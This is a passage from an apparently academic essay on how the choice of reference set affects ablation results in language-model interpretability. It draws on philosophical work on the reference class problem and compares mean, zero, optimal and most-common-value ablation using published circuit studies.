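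In probability, the need for reliable statistics rules out a class containing only Smith, because we don't know whether its frequency is 0 or 1 until Smith has died or survived. Thorn notes that if such imprecise information could override the figures for broader classes, nobody could ever use those figures.

Reichenbach's rule is to use the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. Taken literally, it always selects the prompt itself, because one clean run gives the head's exact activation on that prompt, with no sampling error. Sampling error is a problem only for small sets of more than one prompt.

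For a prediction, a class that resembles the case more closely is better, other things being equal. Smith's class of one would be best if we could learn its frequency, because we would then know what happens to him. A researcher doing ablation already knows the activation. She needs the reference set as a comparison, to supply a value the head could have had if the prompt had been different in some respect. If the set predicts the actual activation more accurately, the ablation removes less.

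The analogy also fails because a reference set doesn't have to contain the prompt under test, whereas Smith belongs to every class that Venn considers for him. The three-name prompts that Wang and colleagues used, for example, don't include the sentence about Mary and John or any other task prompt. We can use rules for choosing among the classes a case belongs to when deciding between task prompts and pretraining text, but not when deciding whether to use altered prompts instead.

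Reichenbach's rule is still useful if the researcher stops narrowing the class for a different reason. She can match the reference prompts to the task prompt in template, name order and vocabulary, but not in the information she is testing for. If she wants to know whether the head carries the identity of the repeated name, she should stop at the third row of the table. In the fourth row, every prompt in the group repeats the same name, so the mean preserves the information she wanted to remove.

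### Which differences count

Salmon thought we should narrow a class only by factors that change the probability, rather than make it as narrow as possible. His example is the chance that a 42-year-old American steeplejack with advanced lung cancer will be alive in ten years. We should narrow the class by age, occupation and illness because they all change the survival rate. Narrowing it by eye colour or licence plate number, which don't affect the rate, only leaves us with fewer records.

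He calls a class homogeneous for an attribute if no further division of the class changes the frequency of that attribute. His rule is to choose the broadest homogeneous class that the case belongs to. For the steeplejack, this means dividing by illness but not by eye colour.

Following the mathematician Richard von Mises, Salmon counts only divisions that we could make without knowing the outcome. When we draw balls from an urn, we can use "every third draw" as a subclass, but not "every draw of a red ball."

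The same restriction applies to ablation. If a researcher keeps only the reference prompts on which the head's output is close to zero, she has chosen the replacement value directly, and calling it a typical activation would be misleading. She can't adjust the value this way when she selects prompts by properties of the text, unless she tries many sets and reports only one.

Homogeneity is harder to apply, because a class can be homogeneous for one attribute but not for another. Cosma Shalizi, explaining Salmon's idea, groups cases by the outcome to be explained, so a difference between two cases is relevant only if it puts them in different groups. In Salmon's examples, the attribute is clear from the question, such as being red when we ask about the chance of a red ball. But the question "Does this head matter?" doesn't specify an attribute.

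Suppose the researcher takes the head's activation as the attribute. A network normally computes the same activation for the same input, so her situation resembles a world without chance. Salmon (1974), in *Comments on 'Hempel's ambiguity' by J. Alberto Coffa*, discusses Coffa's view that the only homogeneous classes are those in which every member has the attribute or none does. Salmon had rejected this view for physics in 1971, arguing that no way of sorting the atoms of a radioactive sample in advance changes the share that decay in a given time.

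Ordinary network activations have no counterpart to radioactive decay. A class that is homogeneous for the activation contains only inputs that produce exactly the same activation, so averaging over it returns the original value. Ablation with the broadest homogeneous class therefore changes nothing, just as with the narrowest possible class.

Taking the right answer as the attribute doesn't work either. The broadest class homogeneous for the answer "Mary" contains every prompt whose answer is "Mary". The head's mean activation over that class preserves whatever the head contributes to "Mary" in particular.

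Salmon's distinction between relevant and irrelevant differences is useful once the researcher exempts the information she is testing. She can then look for the broadest set of prompts in which no *other* feature on her list changes the head's mean activation. Suppose she uses three-name prompts to test whether a head responds to repetition, and her list contains the template and the gift. The head averages 3.0 on some templates and 2.2 on others, but 2.61 when the gift is a drink and 2.59 when it is a book, each with a standard error of 0.05 (invented figures). She should compute separate means for the templates but not for the gifts.

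This procedure gives a measurable reason for matching templates, which Wang and colleagues did on grammatical grounds. Its results can also differ between models, since Franco and colleagues found that circuits grouped by name order in GPT-2 small but by wording in Pythia-160M.

The list of features has to be finite. Any two prompts with different activations differ in some property of their text, so an unlimited search for relevant features would again narrow the class to a single prompt. Roth and Tolbert (2025) raise a similar difficulty for probability in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*. Conditions like Salmon's cover every possible way of dividing a class, and they give little guidance to someone with finite data.

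Salmon also admits that his rule doesn't always give one answer. He imagines an urn from which red comes up in a quarter of the prime-numbered draws (the second, third, fifth and so on) and in three quarters of the even-numbered draws. Both classes are homogeneous and infinite. Only the second draw belongs to both, because 2 is the only even prime, and the rule allows either one quarter or three quarters as its probability of red. A researcher would face the same problem with two reference sets that share only the prompt under test, because their overlap contains only the original activation.

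### Necessary relative to what?

Salmon thought the choice of class was a special difficulty for people who define probability by frequencies or by the tendency of a physical setup to produce an outcome. He thought it did not arise for people who treat probability as a degree of belief or as the support that evidence gives to a hypothesis. In 2007 the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that it arises for these people too, and for those who define probability by counting equally possible outcomes.

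Some theories of probability treat the chance that the 60-year-old smoker from the earlier example will reach 80 as a degree of evidential support, and others treat it as a tendency. The first kind requires choosing which evidence to include, and the second requires choosing how to describe the setup. Hájek accepts that some versions of these theories avoid the problem, but argues that they do so by leaving unexplained why probabilities should guide what we believe and do.

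Hájek then separates a metaphysical problem from an epistemological one. The metaphysical problem is what the woman's probability of reaching 80 is. Hájek answers that a probability always relates an outcome to a condition. Her probability of reaching 80 is 65 percent given that she is 60, and 40 percent given that she smokes. Textbooks usually define such conditional probabilities in terms of unconditional ones, but Hájek takes the conditional ones as basic, so there is no unconditional probability on which the two figures could conflict. The epistemological problem is which of these conditional probabilities should guide us, and Hájek concedes that it remains unsolved.

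His answer to the metaphysical problem transfers easily to ablation. A head is necessary only relative to a reference set, just as it is necessary only for a particular behaviour, on particular prompts, and by a particular cutoff. Two researchers who reach opposite conclusions using different sets therefore don't contradict each other.

Miller and colleagues reach a similar position from their experiments, without discussing probability. They write, "The task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology." For the indirect object circuit, they recommend zero ablation to someone who wants to include the mechanism that determines that a name should come next, and mean ablation to someone who takes that as given. The second recommendation assumes a reference set in which a name always comes next, so the choice depends on the set at least as much as on the type of ablation.

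One might object that "it depends on the reference set" doesn't answer the question, because people who ask whether a head is needed want to learn something about the model. Such an answer may also seem to make every finding trivial, if a researcher can find some set that gives the result she wants.

The usual reply is that asking how much an ablation damages a model's answers is incomplete without specifying the set the replacement comes from, like asking how far away Leeds is without giving a starting point. The damage a particular replacement does is still a fact about the model, just as the distance from York to Leeds is a fact about the world, and preferring a different set doesn't change it. The reply is right, but it solves only the counterpart of Hájek's metaphysical problem, and a researcher who accepts it still has to decide which set to use.

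No component is necessary relative to every set of prompts, because a replacement taken from the set that contains only the prompt under test never causes any damage. A researcher therefore can't avoid choosing a set by requiring necessity relative to all of them. A component can, however, be dispensable relative to every set. If the rest of the network doesn't use a head's output on the task prompts, no replacement for that output does any harm. An unqualified claim that a component does nothing can therefore be true, at least while the rest of the model is intact. To make a strong claim of necessity, a researcher has to name a limited family of sets and report that the result holds for all of them.

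The purpose of the experiment often narrows the choice. An engineer who wants to shrink a model by deleting a head will put a constant in its place, perhaps zero, so she should test with that constant. Whether the head is needed then has a definite answer, because the deletion determines the replacement.

The purpose of an explanation is usually to account for a contrast. Merrick and Taly (2020) accordingly chose reference inputs to fit the contrast they wanted to explain. For example, if a bank's model rejects a loan application, the applicant may want to know why it rejected hers when it accepted others. Accepted applications are then the natural comparison. If she wants to know why it rejected her this year but not last year, the comparison should be her own earlier application.

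The same approach works for the sentence about Mary and John. The question "Why 'Mary' rather than 'John'?" requires otherwise matching prompts to which "John" is the right answer, while "Why a name rather than some other word?" requires sentences that continue with something other than a name. A head could be necessary for one contrast but not for the other. Choosing a contrast leaves some details open, since a prompt can favour "John" because he is mentioned once or because his name comes first. But it excludes many sets and helps a reader judge whether the remaining ones suit the claim.

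### Is the training distribution special?

Some researchers would rather use one reference class for every question, and the obvious candidate is the text the model was trained on. Venn noticed that people rarely argue about the class when there seems to be a natural one. For most questions about a man's lifespan, everyone starts with human beings, rather than animals or men in his street. The training distribution could be the natural class for a language model.

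Pretraining text has advantages as a reference class besides familiarity. Training adjusted each part of the network to work with the outputs of the others on this text, so the rest of the network could have relied on a head's average output over it as a constant. Nobody chose the text to make a particular head look important. Using one mean per head for every task also makes effects on different tasks easier to compare. Averaging over pretraining text can expose parts of a mechanism that paired prompts hide.

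The pretraining distribution shaped the weights, but that doesn't make it the right comparison for every question about them. Human beings are a natural class, yet an insurer would obviously be wrong to give a man with lung cancer the average human life expectancy. Salmon calls it a serious error to use a class when we know a relevant way to divide it and nothing prevents us from doing so. Pretraining text is very far from homogeneous.

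An advocate of the broad set could fairly reply that Salmon's standard is about predicting the case accurately, which is not the purpose of ablation. But the broad set also changes many things at once, so a researcher who asked only about repetition can't tell whether the loss of repetition caused the damage.

A reference class drawn from training data also depends on which stage of training is used. Developers usually train a language model further after pretraining, on conversations or on problems that require long reasoning. The heads that Park and colleagues studied became active during training on such reasoning problems. For those heads, the reasoning problems are as natural a reference class as the pretraining text, and the two classes give different mean activations.

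The training distribution is therefore a reasonable default for claims about what a head contributes across everything the model does or for comparing many heads on many tasks. A matched set usually gives a clearer answer to a question about a specific piece of information.

### Many predictions at once

Roth and Tolbert agree that statistics can't settle the probability for one individual. Instead of looking for the right class, as some philosophers do, they argue that the problem shrinks when somebody makes thousands of predictions, because frequent disagreements between two prediction models can expose errors in at least one of them.

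Their example is a hospital that uses a model to predict which patients will have to return within 12 weeks. A model passes their test on a reference class if its average prediction for the class is close to the share of patients in the class who return. Two models could pass this test for every class the hospital has checked, such as each age group and each diagnosis, and still disagree about many individual patients.

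The hospital then takes the patients for whom the models' predictions differ by more than some margin ε and splits them into two new classes, those for whom model 1 gives the higher figure and those for whom model 2 does. Within each class, the models' average predictions also differ by more than ε, so the actual share of patients who return can't be within ε/2 of both averages. At least one model therefore fails the test on that class. The hospital corrects that model and repeats the procedure.

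In an invented example, model 1 predicts an average return rate of 30 percent for a group containing 20 percent of patients, model 2 predicts 50 percent, and 46 percent return. Adding 16 percentage points to model 1's predictions for this group lowers its mean squared error on the group by 0.16², or about 0.026, and its error over all patients by about 0.005. Every correction lowers one model's error, and the error can't fall below zero, so the procedure has to end, which it can do only when the models rarely disagree by more than the margin.

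Roth and Tolbert estimate how many rounds and records are needed for two models whose mean squared error is at most 0.1. To make them agree to within 5 percentage points on 95 percent of patients, the hospital would need on the order of 800 rounds and 34,000 patient records. The probability for any one patient may still be disputed, but the hospital no longer has two equally well-supported models that would lead it to send nurses to very different patients.

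A researcher who ablates all 156 heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small with two reference sets also gets many results at once, so she can follow the first part of this procedure. She can list the components that look necessary with only one of the sets and group them by which set that is. If most components in one group respond to repetition, she has learned that the two sets differ in how they treat repetition.

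She can't copy the rest, because she has nothing that corresponds to the patients who return. The hospital's two models predict the same event, and one proves less accurate. But the two ablations are different interventions with different effects, and she may have measured both perfectly.

Looking for a replacement that suits many reference classes at once would not help. Roth and Tolbert's test requires predictions to have the right average in every class. Replacement values pass the corresponding test if their average matches the head's actual average within every class of prompts, including each template and each name order. The head's original activations pass this test, so repeatedly correcting the replacements would move them towards those activations, and therefore towards no ablation.

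The full argument does apply when a researcher uses ablation to forecast something she can observe later. Suppose a developer plans to remove a head permanently and then train the model briefly to repair the damage. For each prompt, ablation with pretraining text gives one forecast of whether the repaired model will get it wrong, and ablation with altered prompts gives another. After the repair, the developer can check both forecasts on tens of thousands of prompts and correct them wherever they disagree. She would also learn which reference set gave the better forecasts, though only for this way of removing and repairing a head.

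## Replacement values meant to avoid the choice

Some proposals try to avoid choosing a single reference set. Li and Janson replace the component's activation with the constant that reduces task performance the least, a method they call optimal ablation. Another proposal uses the component's most common activation. A third uses several reference sets and reports the results for all of them.

### The least damaging constant

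Li and Janson ask how well the model could have done on the task without the component. To ablate component A, they replace its activation on every task prompt with the same constant:

*a*_opt = the value of *a* that minimises the average over task prompts *x* of *L*(*M*_A(*x*, *a*), *M*(*x*)).

*L* measures how far the ablated model's output is from the original, and for the indirect object task it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. There is no formula for *a*_opt, so the search starts with the component's mean over the task prompts and adjusts it in small steps that reduce *L*.

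Li and Janson's argument builds on their distinction between deleting information and inserting misleading information. Any replacement that doesn't depend on the prompt deletes everything the component's activation carried about the prompt. If one such replacement does more damage than another, they attribute the extra damage to misleading information. Replacing the activation with the least damaging constant should then come closest to measuring the effect of deletion alone. That constant might be a value that later components treat as no information, or a compromise between many possible prompts.

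No input-independent replacement does less average damage than *a*_opt. Let *g*(*a*) be the average damage on the task prompts when the researcher inserts *a* every time. If she draws replacements at random without regard to the prompt, her expected damage is the average of *g* over the values she might draw. That average can't be lower than the smallest value of *g*, which is *g*(*a*_opt). Zero and mean ablation are special cases in which every draw gives the same value. The argument doesn't apply to paired replacement, because its value depends on the prompt.

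On the indirect object task, the differences were large:

| Replacement | Average damage per component | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this method's (median component) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% |
| Random draw | 0.0559 | 17.7% |
| Task-prompt mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% |

Li and Janson's reasoning implies that about two thirds of the damage from mean ablation on the median component came from misleading information. Of the methods compared with paired replacement, optimal ablation ranked the components most similarly to it, with a rank correlation of 0.907.

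They then searched for circuits and ablated everything outside them. With 1,000 connections, the best circuits under optimal ablation diverged from the full model 32 percent less than the best ones under paired replacement, 62 percent less than those under means, and 88 percent less than those under random draws.

Under optimal ablation, the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand also came closer to the best circuit of the same size, which had only 29 percent less divergence. Under the other methods, the search found circuits with fewer connections and 84 to 85 percent less divergence than the hand-made one. Li and Janson count this in favour of their method, since the hand-made circuit came from a detailed study of the model and probably contains the important parts. But the same result could occur if well-chosen constants make up for missing connections, which would make the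 choice of connections matter less.

### What later tests found

Mueller and colleagues included optimal ablation in their benchmark as a method of searching for circuits. They fitted the constants before using them in edge attribution patching, because fitting them during the search would have taken too much computation. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, the average distance from the full model was 0.30 with optimal constants and 0.29 with means. On multiple-choice questions in Qwen 2.5 0.5B, optimal constants did better, at 0.11 against 0.21 for means. Paired replacement did better than both, but the benchmark also used it for scoring. They did not run optimal ablation on the larger models because of the computation required.

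Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes as well as its right answers. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 indirect object prompts. When optimal constants replaced the activations outside the hand-made circuit (optimal ablation), the circuit agreed with the model on almost every prompt the model got right, but on only 10 percent of those the model got wrong. When means replaced those activations instead, the circuit reproduced 15 percent of the errors. Circuits from three automatic methods reproduced between 8 and 44 percent of the errors under optimal ablation.

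Errors are rare in this task, so the fitting procedure has little reason to preserve them. Only 135 of the 13,000 prompts that Zhang and colleagues used to fit the constants were ones the model got wrong. But rarity can't be the whole explanation. On a task of completing Python documentation, a small model was wrong about 35 percent of the time, and one circuit of 500 connections gave these results:

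| Replacement outside the circuit | Agreement where the model is right | Agreement where the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| Optimal constant | 89.9% | 60.0% |

The optimal constants made the circuit much better at reproducing right answers and somewhat worse at reproducing wrong ones, although they were fitted to match the model's output in both cases. But for two of the four documentation circuits, optimal constants reproduced more errors than means did.

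### The prompts used for fitting

Optimal ablation has no separate reference set, but the constant still depends on the prompts over which the researcher minimises the damage. This dependence is easy to calculate for the toy component from earlier, whose margin is 2*u* + *s*·*v*. Here *u* marks a repeated name, *v* shows which name it is, and the clean margin is 3.

Suppose the researcher measures damage as the squared difference from 3. Averaged over equal numbers of John and Mary prompts, the damage from a constant (*u*, *v*) is

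½(2*u* + *v* − 3)² + ½(2*u* − *v* − 3)² = (2*u* − 3)² + *v*².

This is zero at (1.5, 0). The constant contains no information about which name is repeated, yet it restores the margin to exactly 3 on every prompt. By this test the component is dispensable, but only because the test uses a value the component never outputs (*u* is always 0 or 1).

Now suppose she fits the constant on a broader set in which only a share *p* of the passages repeat a name. For the other passages, let *s* be 0, so that the clean margin is 0. The average damage is then

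*p*[(2*u* − 3)² + *v*²] + (1 − *p*)(2*u*)²,

which is smallest at *u* = 1.5*p* and *v* = 0. On the original task prompts, the margin drops by 3 − 3*p*.

| Share of fitting passages that repeat a name | Best constant | Drop on the task prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | (1.5, 0) | 0 |
| 50% | (0.75, 0) | 1.5 |
| 10% | (0.15, 0) | 2.7 |

If a drop above 2 makes a component necessary, this one is necessary only when *p* is below one third. Li and Janson's definition would exclude the broader sets because it requires the researcher to fit the constant on the task itself. But she still chooses which prompts make up the task. If they all call for a name, the fitted constant can preserve that signal, as a task-prompt mean does, or strengthen it.

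*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026), a paper on shrinking networks by replacing units with constants, gives an approximate formula that shows this dependence directly. For a single neuron, the best constant is

(Σ *h*·*a*) / (Σ *h*) − (Σ *g*) / (Σ *h*),

where the sums run over the chosen samples, *a* is the neuron's activation on each one, and *g* and *h* are the gradient and curvature of the loss. The first term is a mean that gives more weight to samples on which the loss is more sensitive. If the loss measures distance from the clean output, *g* is zero and only this weighted mean remains, so the constant lies between the neuron's lowest and highest activations. A component that writes several numbers has no such guarantee. The weights become matrices, and for the toy component the weighted mean is (1.5, 0).

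The researcher also has to decide which token positions share a constant. Li and Janson fitted a separate constant for each position when they ablated single components, but used one constant for all positions after the first when they tested circuits. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026), which uses optimal ablation to simplify transformers before translating them into short programs, fits one constant for the whole sequence.

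### Should the constant be a realistic value?

One of Li and Janson's reasons for accepting constants that a component never outputs is that almost any ablation creates an unrealistic state. Activations are so closely related that a neuron's value can usually be inferred from others in its layer. Replacing one activation therefore produces a combination that wouldn't occur naturally, even if the new value is common on its own. They judge a replacement by whether it gives later components misleading information.

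They also argue that a constant can't do any of the component's work, because it is the same for every prompt. They admit that the constant might activate a mechanism the model doesn't normally use for the task. But they think a model is unlikely to have many dormant mechanisms that could do a complex task, because these would waste capacity.

Fitting constants for a whole circuit in GPT-2 small can involve up to about 19,000 adjustable numbers, so Li and Janson checked whether the constants alone could produce the behaviour. They fitted constants for randomly chosen circuits and for circuits found by their search method. On the indirect object task, the divergence was 2.72 for the random circuits and 0.18 for the circuits found by search. They stopped the fitting early to save computation, but in a smaller test, more fitting hardly helped the random circuits.

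This is good evidence that constants can't turn an arbitrary set of connections into a working circuit. The constants still helped, since random circuits had a divergence of 4.53 with means. The check is also less relevant when a researcher ablates one component and leaves the rest of the model intact, because the constant can then strengthen a mechanism that already works.

This happens in the toy example, where the later components respond to *u* in their usual way but more strongly than on any real prompt, so no dormant mechanism is involved. The task-prompt mean, (1, 0), lowers the margin by 1, the same amount the component had contributed by identifying the repeated name. But by Li and Janson's reasoning, the whole drop would be due to misleading information, because (1.5, 0) does no damage. The effect might be weaker in a real network, since Ahmad and colleagues found that responses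 level off outside the usual range.

The researcher could restrict the constant to values between those the component outputs. Over the task prompts, *u* is always 1, so the best permitted constant is (1, 0) and the drop is 1. Over prompts with three different names, the only permitted constant is (0, 0) and the drop is 3. She would still have to choose a reference set, this time to define which values are realistic.

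Optimal ablation gives stronger evidence when the damage is large than when it is small. If the best constant does serious damage, so does every other replacement that ignores the prompt, whichever reference set it comes from. Little damage shows only that some constant works, and that constant may be unlike anything the component outputs on real text.

### The most common activation

*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) proposed replacing each neuron's activation with its most common value. A neuron here is one of the numbers an attention head computes before its final output step. The paper found that most neurons' activations were distributed roughly symmetrically around zero. A minority were not, and one example had two peaks, neither at zero. The mean activation of such a neuron can fall between the peaks, at a value the neuron rarely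 takes.

Some researchers hypothesize that a neuron has a default activation when the input contains nothing it responds to. Replacing its output with any constant removes the same information, but a constant further from the default adds more noise. To find the default, they sort the neuron's activations over a dataset into narrow bins and use the middle of the bin with the most values.

They tested this by ablating random halves of the attention neurons in several models. The figures are the percentage of tokens each model predicted correctly. RoBERTa fills in hidden words, while the other two continue the text.

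| Replacement | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1 | 60.1 | 73.0 |
| Most common value | 44.5 | 51.3 | 52.6 |
| Mean | 42.4 | 49.7 | 51.1 |
| Zero | 41.8 | 48.0 | 48.7 |
| Activations from random characters | 26.0 | 27.0 | 18.6 |
| Activations from random tokens | 27.5 | 26.1 | 24.8 |
| Activations from text written by OPT | 29.9 | 17.9 | 16.1 |

The most common value did best in all three, but it beat the mean by only about 1.5 to 2 points, and some results varied by that much depending on which neurons were randomly selected. When Pochinkov and colleagues ablated 90 percent of the neurons in RoBERTa, the most common value was the worst of the three constants. In an image classifier, the three constants did about equally well.

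The last three rows use the same method with different reference sets. For Mistral, switching the reference set from text generated by OPT to random characters raised accuracy by 9 points, several times the difference in accuracy between using the most common value and using the mean.

Replacing an activation with its most common value also requires a reference set, because the researcher has to count activations over some collection of inputs. In the toy example, *u* is usually 0 in web text and always 1 in the task prompts. The most common web value of *v* is also 0, so the web replacement is (0, 0) and the drop is 3. Over balanced task prompts, *v* has no single most common value. If there were slightly more John prompts, that value would be +1, and the drop would be 0 on prompts that repeat John and 2 on those that repeat Mary.

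Small changes in the collection can affect the result more when the replacement is the most common value than when it is the mean. If the share of passages with a repeated name rises from 49 to 51 percent, the most common value of *u* changes from 0 to 1, and the drop falls from 3 to 1. With the mean, the drop falls only from 2.02 to 1.98. Because the researcher found the most common value of each number separately, the replacement at 51 percent is (1, 0), which the component never outputs.

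### Reporting several reference sets

A researcher can also accept that the result depends on the reference set and report how much it varies. Gong and colleagues report a range of results over four kinds of replacement. But they took the mean, the random draws and the noise from the same prompts, so the range doesn't include the effect of changing the reference set.

The four reference sets in the first toy example gave drops of 0 (prompts that repeat the same name), 1 (all task prompts), 2.8 (web text) and 3 (prompts with three names). Without the first set, which was matched to each prompt and could do no damage, the drops range from 1 to 3.

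The worst case depends on the claim. The researcher can call the component necessary only if even the smallest drop exceeds her cutoff, and dispensable only if even the largest drop doesn't. With a cutoff of 2 and drops ranging from 1 to 3, she can't make either claim. Adding more sets can only widen the range, so both claims become harder to support.

Leaving sets out has the opposite effect. A researcher who reports only web text and three-name prompts gets a range of 2.8 to 3 and can call the component necessary. Another who reports only the two sets of task prompts gets 0 to 1 and can call it dispensable. Both ranges are accurate, and reporting either one looks like a robustness check.

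In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) developed a much stricter worst-case test for circuits. The researcher chooses a continuous region of inputs, which contains infinitely many images. The circuit passes only if its output stays within a set distance of the full model's, whichever input in the region supplies the activations outside the circuit. The inputs can't all be tried one by one, so Hadad and colleagues use software that proves a bound for the entire region.

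They tested small image classifiers and checked how many circuits found with zeros or means would pass:

| Dataset | Found with zeros | Found with means | Average time to find a circuit that always passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 46.4% | 33.3% | 90 minutes |
| MNIST (digits) | 58.0% | 55.7% | 12 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 38.0% | 40.5% | 48 minutes |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 57.1% | 63.3% | 3 minutes |

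The circuits that always passed were about the same size as the others, so the stricter test did not require keeping much more of the network. But searching with zeros or means took less than a second, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current proof software can't handle state-of-the-art models. The researcher also still chooses the region, and a proof that covers every slightly altered version of a photograph doesn't cover a photograph of something else.

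Trying a few sets is practical for a language model. Ablating 156 components on 1,000 prompts takes 156,000 runs with one mean and 624,000 with four. Searching for circuits takes more compute, because the researcher may have to repeat the search for each set.

Sampling error also widens the range. If four sets have the same true effect and each is estimated independently with a standard error of 0.1, the largest and smallest estimates will still differ by about 0.2 on average.

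Someone still has to choose the sets, and a researcher who picks them after seeing the results can leave out the inconvenient ones. To prevent this, she could publish the list in advance or ask a critic of her claim to write it, or the organisers of a benchmark could fix the list for everyone. A range over the eight altered prompts from Mueller and colleagues would be easy to compare between studies, but it would not include the effect of averaging over pretraining text.
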